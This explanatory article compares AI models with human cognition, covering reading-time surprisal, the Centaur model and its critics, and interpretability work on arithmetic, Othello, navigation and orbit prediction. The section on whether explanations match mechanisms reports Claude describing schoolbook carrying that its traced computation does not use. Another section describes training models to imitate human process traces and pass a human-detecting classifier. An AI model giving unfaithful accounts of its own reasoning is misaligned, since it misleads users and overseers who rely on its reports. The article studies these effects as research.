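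Reaction times offer another comparison. People read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict from the words before it. Psycholinguists measure this with *surprisal*, which a language model can supply:

surprisal = −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Early studies found that the better a model predicted the next word, the better its surprisals fitted reading times.

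In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported the opposite for newer models. Within several families of language models, the larger ones predicted the next word better but fitted people's reading times less well. They were too good at predicting words that slow human readers down, such as names. Oh and Schuler also found that the fit was best after about two billion tokens of training text, then worsened. In later work with Shisen Yue, they traced much of the effect to rare words, which large models learn to predict from more text than any person could read.

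So a model can improve at a task by becoming less like people. The result also complicates the idea that harder tasks push networks and brains towards the same solution. But the result may apply only to a model's final output. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues reported in 2025 that predictions from the earlier layers of large models fit human reading data at least as well as those from small models. A large model might therefore have intermediate steps that resemble human reading even though its final predictions do not.

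### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to match people's choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, assembled data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The researchers turned each person's session into text. In one experiment, participants decided whether to plant various trees in two gardens. The text for that experiment gives the instructions, followed by each tree's features, the key the person pressed and the points they won.

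Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They kept its weights fixed and trained a small correction to each layer. If **X** is the input to a layer and **W** its table of weights, the new output is

**Y** = **XW** + *α***XL**<sub>1</sub>**L**<sub>2</sub>

The table **L**<sub>1</sub> reduces the input to eight numbers, **L**<sub>2</sub> expands these to the size of the output, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, this takes about 131,000 new weights, compared with 67 million in a full table. Across the whole model, the new weights came to 0.15 per cent of the original number. The training counted only errors in predicting people's responses, not the rest of the text.

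To measure the fit, Binz and colleagues used the *negative log-likelihood*, averaged over *N* responses:

NLL = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response, after receiving everything earlier in that person's session. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

They trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment, then tested it on the remaining participants and on experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the NLL for Centaur, for Llama without the extra training, and for cognitive models that psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment. The rows are not comparable because the number of possible answers varies.

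| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines (trained on two, or on more than three) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

An NLL of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the person's actual choice (e<sup>−0.44</sup> ≈ 0.64), compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its biggest lead, with three slot machines, is less impressive because the cognitive model did little better than guessing, which would score ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Binz and colleagues had set that model's parameters using a two-machine experiment.

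The task with a new story is the *two-step task*. In the original version, the participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. On the planet, the participant picks one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. If a ship makes a rare flight to the other planet and the participant finds treasure there, somebody who repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same ship again. Somebody who uses what they know about where each ship usually flies will switch to the ship that normally goes to that planet. People differ in how much they use each strategy. In the new version, magic carpets replace the spaceships.

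Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the model. In the two-step task, its simulated players showed the same range of strategies as people. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur's average score was 54.1 and people's was 52.8.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur against human response times indirectly, using Hick's law, which says that people take longer to choose when they are more uncertain. The spread of Centaur's probabilities over the options accounted for more of the variation in nearly four million human response times (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.87) than Llama's (0.75) or the cognitive models' (0.77). This isn't evidence that Centaur goes through the same steps as people. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that the spread comes from the same probabilities that Binz and colleagues had trained to match people's choices, so it adds little independent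 information. This version of *R*<sup>2</sup> also includes variation that the analysis attributes to differences between groups in the data, so it overstates how much Centaur's uncertainty explains.

### What Centaur's makers claimed

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition", but say that turning it into a unified theory of cognition is a task for future research. Pirolli (2025) writes in *Not Even Wrong* that an earlier draft presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition. Pirolli thinks Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. The headline of Helmholtz Munich's press release, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, goes beyond what the paper's results support.

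The paper gives a good example of how a model that predicts choices without explaining them can still help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each of which four experts had rated as good or bad. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation, which was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had preferred a product with fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. A revised rule, which combines the two considerations in a form people can read, scored 71.7.

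Here, Centaur showed that the remaining choices were predictable, so it was worth looking for a better rule. It could do this whether or not it makes decisions as people do.

### Taking the instructions away

A person needs to know what an experiment is about to take part in it sensibly. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur does, using the four tasks on which it fitted people best. They changed its input in three ways:

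- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each trial.
- They removed everything except the sequence of the person's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J at every choice, regardless of anything else in the text.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks without the instructions, and also with the misleading instruction. It did better than them on two tasks when given only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But it did significantly better on every task with the original text than with any of the changed versions, so it does use some of the information they removed.

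The result for the bare sequence of choices is the most damaging. A program can predict key presses quite well without any information about what the keys do. If people in some experiment pressed the same key as last time on 85 per cent of trials, a program that used only this tendency would have an NLL of 0.42, slightly better than Centaur's average over all the experiments. The tendency is a real fact about people, but a program can use it without representing trees or gardens. It would also work for new participants and new cover stories. Centaur's success with both therefore rules out simple memorisation of the training sessions but not this kind of shortcut.

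The other two results are harder to interpret. In the garden task, the record of each trial still describes the tree, the key and the points, and sometimes mentions what the person would have won by planting the tree. A human reader could work out most of the task from that. In the test with the order to output J, Centaur had been trained to predict what participants did, not to obey the text. The record showed a person who had not been pressing J every time, so a good forecaster would have ignored the order too. The test does reveal a problem with using Centaur as a stand-in for a participant, because a real participant would probably follow that instruction.

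Xie and Zhu had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, after removing crucial information from the instructions. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that Liu and Ding had not refuted the broader research programme, since they tested only four tasks and Centaur did best with the full text. He said they had, however, shifted the burden of proof. His assessment seems fair. Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions by the time the article was published.

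### Centaur outside its training data

Other critics have tested whether Centaur has human limits. A *Science* news story, reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), described some of these tests. Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and they could get it to give reaction times of one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that the most basic constraints on human cognition do not limit the model, so simple changes to an experiment can produce wildly implausible behaviour.

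A language model can access all the digits in its input at once, so it does not need a short-term memory like a person's. Nothing in Centaur's design makes it forget, so it would forget only if its training data showed people forgetting. The digit test is therefore better evidence about the mechanism than another accurate prediction on a familiar task.

Researchers also disagree about how well Centaur simulates people on tasks like those it trained on. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) recommends using models like Centaur to generate artificial data, which the paper describes as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour, provided that researchers keep checking the data against real people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted people's choices well but that its own behaviour differed systematically from theirs. One of the paper's tests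 used a task in which people have to adapt after the rewards change. A model can predict choices well but simulate them poorly because, when it predicts a person's next choice, it receives that person's real history every time. When it generates its own choices, its small errors become part of the history and can accumulate.

### Can a system that is nothing like a mind do as well?

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that Centaur's results do not require human-like processing, by getting similar results from language models with no special training on psychological experiments. Using their LAPITHS framework, they gave five of these models the two-step task, along with notes about its rewards that a search program retrieved for each decision. Each model answered 150 times for each of 300 human decisions, and the researchers used the share of answers that matched the person's choice as the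 model's estimated probability of that choice.

The best of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, had an NLL of 0.54, and the worst, DeepSeek-R1, had 0.58. The published figures for the version with magic carpets were 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the cognitive model. Da Pelo and colleagues infer that a good fit to human choices is fairly easy to achieve and is weak evidence about the mechanism.

But the notes given to the models showed which aliens would hand over treasure on the current trial, which no participant could know. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the NLL rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss. The models had therefore not repeated Centaur's achievement of predicting choices from a person's history. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a system can get close to Centaur's score using information that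 participants never have.

Da Pelo and colleagues' test with brain scans has a similar weakness. They asked the models to guess the activity of 14 brain regions at each decision, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human data. But the prompt included an example of such a pattern, so a model could have got a high correlation by repeatedly producing something like it. They acknowledge this and conclude that a correlation across regions is weak evidence of a brain-like process.

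LAPITHS also includes the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which rates how far a model shares the structure of human cognition, how many kinds of ability it covers and how well its performance matches people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, Centaur scored 0.96 for performance but only 0.17 for structure. Its overall score, with structure counting for half, was 0.42.

The structure score depends on four requirements for doing the two-step task as people do. Da Pelo and colleagues judged that Centaur meets only one, keeping information available between a choice and its outcome. They are clearly right that it has no human-like limit on memory. Their judgements on the other two requirements are less secure. They say that Centaur does not learn from each outcome, because its weights stay fixed during the task, but a network with fixed weights can still adjust its choices to earlier outcomes in its input. They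 also say that it does not work out a spaceship's value from where the ship usually flies, but nobody can tell from its design alone whether its activations represent the flight probabilities.

### The course of a response

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared how people and AI systems go about tasks. They gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to three AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model went through the whole set 50 times. The models received screenshots of the same web pages people saw and replied with actions such as clicks.

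For every task, the researchers recorded a main score and several "process" features that psychologists already used. In a gambling task with four decks of cards, they recorded how often a player stayed with a deck after a win and left it after a loss. In memory tasks, they compared recall of the first, middle and last items. In another task, players picked out the images that showed a given object, as in the tests websites use to check that visitors are human. People and models did equally well, but they clicked on the images in different orders.

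On 13 of the 30 tasks, the main scores of people and models did not differ significantly. Rmus and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell people from models on each task. They measured its success as the probability that it rates a random person as more human than a random model run, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On those 13 tasks, it averaged 0.55 with only the main score and 0.88 with the process features.

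This is strong evidence that equal scores can come from different behaviour, but weaker evidence of different thinking, because the "process" here is still observable behaviour. Some of the features, such as how far a click lands from its target, may reflect the difference between a hand moving a mouse and a program sending coordinates. The researchers also have an interest in the result, since three of the four work for a company called Proof of Human.

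Centaur did fairly well on this kind of test. It can process only text, so the researchers used three tasks that they could put into words. They measured how far each model's average on a feature was from the human average, in standard deviations. Centaur was 0.44 away, compared with 1.07 for Gemini, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude. A classifier classified 44 per cent of Centaur's sessions as human, and at most 20 per cent for each of the other three. Training on people's choices therefore gave Centaur some of their habits, which counts against the view that it learned only ways of guessing the next key. Two of the researchers, Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, also co-wrote the Centaur paper.

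Rmus and colleagues then trained other models to imitate the process features directly. To the usual penalty for failing to predict a person's choice, they added a penalty for every feature *k*:

*w<sub>k</sub>* ((*f<sub>k</sub>* − *μ<sub>k</sub>*) / *σ<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>

where *f<sub>k</sub>* is the model's value, *μ<sub>k</sub>* and *σ<sub>k</sub>* are the human average and standard deviation, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that feature. If people repeat their last choice 60 per cent of the time, for example, the training pushes the model towards doing the same. The distance from people fell to 0.22, and the classifier took 66 per cent of the sessions for human on average, and 90.5 per cent for the largest model.

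These models resemble Cummins's third multiplying machine, which times its answers to match a method it does not use. Once developers know which traces an examiner will look at, they can train a model to produce them, and the traces lose much of their value as evidence. Features that the training left out are more informative. When the classifier used only those features, it classified 39 per cent of the sessions as human. When the models did a different task from the one they had trained on, the figure was 20 per cent, hardly more than the 17 per cent for models that had trained only on people's individual choices. If the models had learned to make decisions as people do, they should have kept more of the resemblance when the task changed.

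## What has been found inside networks that give the right answers?

Developers can train a model to reproduce the habits that an examiner looks for in people, so researchers also study what happens between a model's input and its output. They can record and change any activation in an artificial network. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out a network's mechanism from its weights and internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to the 1980s and describes some early findings. In 2014, for example, Zeiler and Fergus showed that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and that later layers responded to more complex patterns.

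### Reading, changing and tracing activations

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to read particular information from a network's activations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used probes to find where the language model Llama 3 8B produces the answer to problems such as 226 − 68. They gave the model many problems, recorded its activations after each layer, and trained a probe to predict the answer from them. On new problems, the probe did well only with activations from about the 16th of the model's 32 layers onwards.

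A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. A complex probe may even compute the answer from other information in the activations. Researchers therefore also use *causal interventions*, in which they change something inside a network and check whether its output changes as it should under a proposed mechanism. They can remove an activation by setting it to zero or to its average value (*ablation*), or replace it with one recorded from a different input (*patching*). Nikankin and colleagues patched Llama's components one at a time on problems like 226 − 68, using activations from problems like 21 + 17. If a replacement made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, that component mattered.

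Researchers can also trace which parts of a network drive a particular output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. A single unit in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model that approximately reproduces Claude's activations using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable things, such as Texas. For a given input, the researchers can graph which features strengthen or weaken which others.

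When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a shortcut. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a sentence about Oakland, and Claude answered Sacramento. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so this is good evidence that Claude used the state as an intermediate step.

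### Addition on a clock face

The networks that researchers understand most completely are small ones that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small *transformer*, the design behind most language models, to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. Transformers have *attention* layers, which move information between positions in the input, and *MLP* layers, which process the information at each position. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

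The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it got nearly all the new pairs right too. Nanda and colleagues found that it had first memorised answers and then gradually built a general procedure. Its score on the training pairs was perfect before and after this change, so the change showed only in its score on the new pairs.

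The general procedure places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, and the sum 10 + 3 goes as follows:

1. Turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. For 10, the angle is 300°, which gives (0.5, −0.866). For 3, it is 90°, which gives (0, 1).
2. Combine them with the rules for the cosine and sine of a sum. The new cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the new sine is −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These belong to an angle of 30°.
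3. Score every possible answer *c* by 0.866 × cos(30° × *c*) + 0.5 × sin(30° × *c*), which equals the cosine of the gap between its angle and 30°. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The network does this on five circles at once. A step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. With only one circle, the correct answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. On the first circle, for example, an answer that is 8 too high lands only 1/113 of a turn from the correct one and scores 0.998. But on two of the other circles it lands far away and gets a negative score. If all five circles count equally, that answer scores about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the correct one.

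Several kinds of evidence support this account. The formula, a weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network did no better than chance when they removed those frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others. The network uses trigonometry, but most people would do the sum another way, such as counting three hours on from 10.

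### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can learn a different procedure for the same task. They trained two transformer designs on modular addition with 59 numbers. The standard transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock. Step 2 of that method multiplies values from the two numbers, which attention layers can do. In the other design, they fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input. That network also put the numbers on a circle, but then took the point halfway between the two being added.

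On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. Other pairs with the same answer, such as 12 + 1 and 7 + 6, have halfway points on the same line through the centre. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues named this method the Pizza.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock does not have. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre of the disc. The same is true of 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10. The scores of the two methods show this difference:

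Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle of one step. The extra factor in the Pizza depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the 12-hour clock, it is 0.97 for 12 and 1, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and 0 for numbers directly opposite each other.

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the methods apart. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the gap between the numbers in the network with fixed attention, but not in the standard network. When the researchers kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The share of sums the network got right rose from 32.8 per cent with one circle to 91.4 per cent with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually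 not opposite on another.

With the same training examples, changing the width of a network or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used more than one method in parallel. On this task at least, networks could learn to give the right answers using different steps.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, just as two programs can both do breadth-first search but store their lists differently. They compare the common pattern to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks they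 examined, each unit responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the sets leave one answer.

McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in many designs, so the designs do seem to share an algorithm at that level of description. But the finer difference still matters for predicting mistakes, because only the Pizza has particular trouble with opposite numbers.

### Arithmetic in language models

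A network that does only modular addition might learn quite a different method from a language model that picks up arithmetic while learning to predict text. Nikankin and colleagues studied four such language models: Pythia, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. They mainly report results for Llama 3 8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

In Llama, a few attention components copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the problem, where MLP layers then build up the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce it. Most of these units follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to a pattern in one of the numbers, such as whether it is even. No single rule gives the answer,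 but many of them each make 158 slightly more likely. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They could sort 91 per cent of the important units into types of rule defined in advance.

The researchers tested the idea by ablating all the units for one type of rule. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the problems because other rules also supported the right answer. Ablating units from several relevant rules at once lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia, whose developers saved copies throughout its training, the same kind of ablation had the expected effect at every stage the researchers examined. They found no sign of an earlier method that the rules had replaced.

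Lindsey and colleagues found a similar split in Claude. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" to get "near 92". Another set worked out the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get an answer ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Claude seems to have memorised sums of single digits, as many people do, but it estimates the total in parallel instead of carrying a 1 from the units to the tens.

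Rules about size and rules about remainders can together determine an answer. If an answer lies between 150 and 160 and ends in 8, it must be 158. Such rules therefore differ less sharply from a robust algorithm than Nikankin and colleagues suggest. The method can still fail. On problems that Llama got wrong, at least as many rules applied as on those it got right, but they supported the correct answer slightly less strongly.

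Claude's method is also more general than the word "heuristic" suggests, because the same feature contributes to several tasks that don't look like arithmetic problems. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in references to the journal *Polymer*, where volume 36 appeared in 1995. Adding the volume number to the year before the journal's first volume, which ends in 9, gives a publication year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where Claude had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended.

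### Does a model's explanation match its mechanism?

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The tracing showed the same parallel routes as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contained many explanations by people, and it could learn to imitate them whether or not they described its own calculation.

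*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more broadly that a model predicts the text of an explanation as it predicts any other text, without access to information about how it reached its answer. If so, the explanation is unlikely to come from introspection.

Other results suggest that this is too strong as a general rule. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models that learned to give explanations consistent with what interpretability methods found inside them, and reports evidence that the explanations drew on privileged access to the models' workings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed a model as it learned to make decisions. Early in training, its decisions correlated 0.82 with the correct ones, but its descriptions of how it decided correlated only 0.25 with its actual decisions. Later, these figures were 0.92 and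 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. Explanations can therefore become more accurate, but a model can become skilled at a task well before it can accurately describe how it does it.

### Good directions from an impossible map

A network can also give good answers about a place or a physical system without an accurate model of it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions between intersections in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as north or east, but no map. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys. Nearly every turn it predicted was possible, and a probe could identify the current intersection from its activations 91 per cent of the time.

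Predicting possible next moves does not show that the network had learned the street map, because this task can be very easy. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random will almost always make a legal move, even though it keeps no record of the board.

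They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the driver has the same destination, the same onward journeys should be possible after both. On this test, the network trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1, and another trained on random routes through the city scored 0.50. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the second network's directions, and the result contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to Manhattan.

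The researchers then forced the networks to take detours by randomly replacing some of their chosen turns with other possible turns. When each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The network trained on wanderings produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time even when the chance was 50 per cent.

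So a network with an impossible implied map can still be good at finding another route. These findings are compatible because the researchers drew the map from the network's output rather than finding it in its activations. Their test of onward journeys also counted a turn as accepted if the network gave it more than a 1 per cent chance, so the test can detect errors that the network rarely makes. The result for shortest routes is more damaging, because that network failed at ordinary navigation as soon as something unexpected happened.

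### Good predictions of orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving round a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not met before. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to

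*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on examples of the force on each planet. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The formulas made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same program found Newton's law when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

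Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate token, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more closely related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues probed the trained network and found only an imprecise map of space. A network cannot work out gravity without accurate distances.

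They made three changes. They gave the network continuous coordinates, added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back it could look. With a long history of positions, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. Two positions are enough in principle, because over a short time step Δ*t*,

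next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)<sup>2</sup>

and gravity supplies the acceleration.

This weakens any claim that transformers can't learn physical laws. But as with the tide tables, we can't tell from accurate predictions alone whether a network is extending an elliptical path or calculating a force.

### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known evidence that a network can build an internal model comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move traps lines of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of past moves does not directly show who owns which disc. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from such lists alone, without the rules or a picture of the board. According to *Automatically Finding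 Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), more than 99 per cent of the transformer's predicted moves are legal.

Probes could recover the whole board from the network's activations. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probes decoded a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The network was therefore using its representation of the board to predict moves.

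*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) answered this concern by testing the same network with much simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations. These probes succeeded once the researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The researchers could then flip a disc by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations.

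*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) extended this to networks that learned two games with different rules. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probe. In another experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The network learned the layout of the board, not just patterns in the names of the moves. The directions representing the board in the two games looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way.

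Vafa and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results. An Othello network trained on artificial games did well when tested on recognising that different openings can lead to the same position, and it coped when its moves were changed. A network trained on championship games failed both tests. Similarly, networks trained on random routes through Manhattan did better than those trained on shortest routes. Expert players and efficient drivers seldom get into unusual situations, so records of their moves and routes may not contain enough information for a network to learn the rest of the board or the city.

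In the 2025 study, the researchers trained Othello networks further on new tasks. These networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When one network had to reproduce the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one, because it had kept the details that mattered for its original task.

These findings are compatible with the editing experiments, because a network can use a board to choose its next move and still make poor use of it when learning something else. The steps that update and read the board may also be piecemeal. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites work that describes the Othello network's internal model as fragmented, and warns that probes can make such a model look sounder than it is. Still, unlike a list of common moves, the network keeps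 track of a position it has never been given and uses it to choose a legal move.

### From small networks to large ones

Othello and modular addition are convenient to study because researchers know the correct rules and can train a network on one of these tasks alone. A language model, however, learns thousands of tasks at once. Nikankin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the algorithms found in small networks extend to large models, and work from 2026 has only partly settled the question.

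Some components seem to recur. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) again found that attention carries the numbers to the end of the problem and that MLP layers produce the result. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that the directions representing digits in Llama 3 are related by rotations, which resembles the circles in the small networks. But *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* says there is still no unified account, because some studies find collections of heuristics and others find more orderly routes for each digit. These findings may differ partly because of how models divide numbers into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that reads digits one at a time might work differently from Llama.

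The methods carry over to other cases more easily than the particular mechanisms do, though not completely. Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried in Claude, and even those explanations covered a small part of what the model was doing. Claude's two routes for 36 + 59 are therefore good evidence of how Claude does that kind of sum, but not of how every language model adds.

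For larger models, much of the evidence is still behavioural. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on long additions, and all of them did poorly as the numbers grew. Most mistakes came from lining up the digits wrongly or from borderline carries, where the model carried a 1 although the digits added up to 9, or failed to carry when they added up to 10. These made up 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The mistakes alone do not show which method the models use. They resemble the slips of somebody adding in columns, but a mechanism that estimates the rough size of a sum would also be least reliable at the border between 9 and 10.

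## Why is a network's mechanism hard to establish even with full access?

Researchers studying a network with open weights can read every weight, record every activation, and rerun the same input with a single number changed. Neuroscientists cannot do this with a brain. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Researchers still disagree about how particular networks get their answers, and the problem arises even in networks with fewer than ten neurons.

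Weights and activations describe a network only at the lowest level. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call these details "known, but opaque". A film of somebody adding on an abacus would likewise show every movement of every bead, but a viewer who didn't know that each rod stands for a digit could not tell which movement was a carry. To work out the method, the viewer has to decide which beads belong together and what they stand for, and researchers have to make the same kind of decision about a network.

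### Shared neurons, spare parts and unused information

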